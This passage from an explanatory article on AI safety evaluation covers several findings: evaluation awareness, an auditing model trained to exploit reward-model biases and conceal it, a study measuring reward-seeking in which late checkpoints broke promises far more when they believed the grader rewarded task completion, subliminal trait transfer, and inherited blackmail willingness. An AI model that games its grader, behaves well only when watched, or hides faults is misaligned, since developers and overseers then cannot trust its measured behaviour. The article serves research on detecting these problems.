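Kaplan's evidence comes from deliberately fine-tuning two small models, not from training on a defective reward. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides the effects of a reward defect in the same way. Still, it is easy to replay the same conversations with reasoning on and off and compare the counts.

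Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites evidence that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. Such mentions roughly doubled between two versions of Olmo 3 that differed only in about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. OpenAI notes that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes it is being monitored, it will do so only where it holds that belief. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the rest. Statistics from ordinary conversations have an advantage here because the prompts weren't written as tests.

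A model could also misbehave only under rare conditions that no test includes, or it could deliberately conceal a fault. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a model trained to exploit reward-model biases and conceal that it does so, which researchers can use to test auditing methods.

### Right behaviour for the wrong reason

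During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do what its developer intends, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, both kinds of model give the same answers, so aggregate statistics on those answers cannot distinguish them, however large the sample.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls the second disposition reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward without hacking it.

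Højmark and colleagues tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards code with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
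3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and a program counts how often each uses double quotation marks.

If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe users as having the opposite preference, because if they described only the grader's, a helpful model might infer that users share it and change its code to suit them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may treat such a statement as false or as a test.

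To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt‑oss‑120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned the same way. The result could also mean that the method somewhat overstates the grader's influence.

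They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and mixed on the other two.

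A further experiment examined honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

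The last column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on output statistics. If a developer's grader rewarded honesty and the model knew it, the developer would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest. The first column shows how much of that honesty depended on the model's beliefs about the grader. The pattern also held in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

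Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests also showed a larger gap. On a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt‑oss‑120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the smaller rise fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

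The o3 results might arise because late checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none sufficient. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

This kind of training may not generally produce the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models trained differently, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Højmark and colleagues measured the increase in only one training run at one company, and outsiders can't repeat that experiment because the checkpoints are private.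 Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders during training without saying so, and that steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour. This is evidence of awareness of graders, not a direct measure of reward-seeking.

No output statistic can reveal reward-seeking on prompts where the grader rewards what the developer wants. An experimenter can measure it by giving the model evidence that the two differ and then counting simple features of its outputs, such as quotation marks or broken promises.

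### Traits with no visible sign in the training data

Removing examples of an unwanted habit from the training data may not be enough to get rid of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

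The effect depends on the two models starting from the same parameters, or nearly so. A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why. Suppose the first model, the teacher, differs from the shared starting point by a small change in parameters Δ_T. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. One small step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs changes its parameters by

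$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is the step size. It follows that

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different parameters, the equation no longer holds. Even with a shared start, it guarantees only the direction for small steps and not that anyone will notice the result.

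Although the trait is invisible in the lists of numbers, asking the student about its favourite animal will show that it answers "owl" more often. Subliminal learning is therefore more of a problem for tracing and repairing a defect than for detecting it.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a related problem in Google DeepMind's work on Gemini. Filtering the fine-tuning data often failed to remove traits that the model seemed to inherit from the teacher model that wrote the example answers. Two of these traits were confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not.

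Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations that Engels and Nanda consider. A filter might also miss mild examples of a trait, which the model then generalises from. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the traits.

OpenAI's removal of creature words from its training data may have had a similar limitation. Answers written by a model with the goblin habit could still pass on some of that habit after a filter has removed every mention of goblins, though nobody has published a test of this. A developer could test it by having a model without the habit rewrite the answers, training one small model on the rewritten set and another on the filtered set, and comparing how often each mentions goblins.
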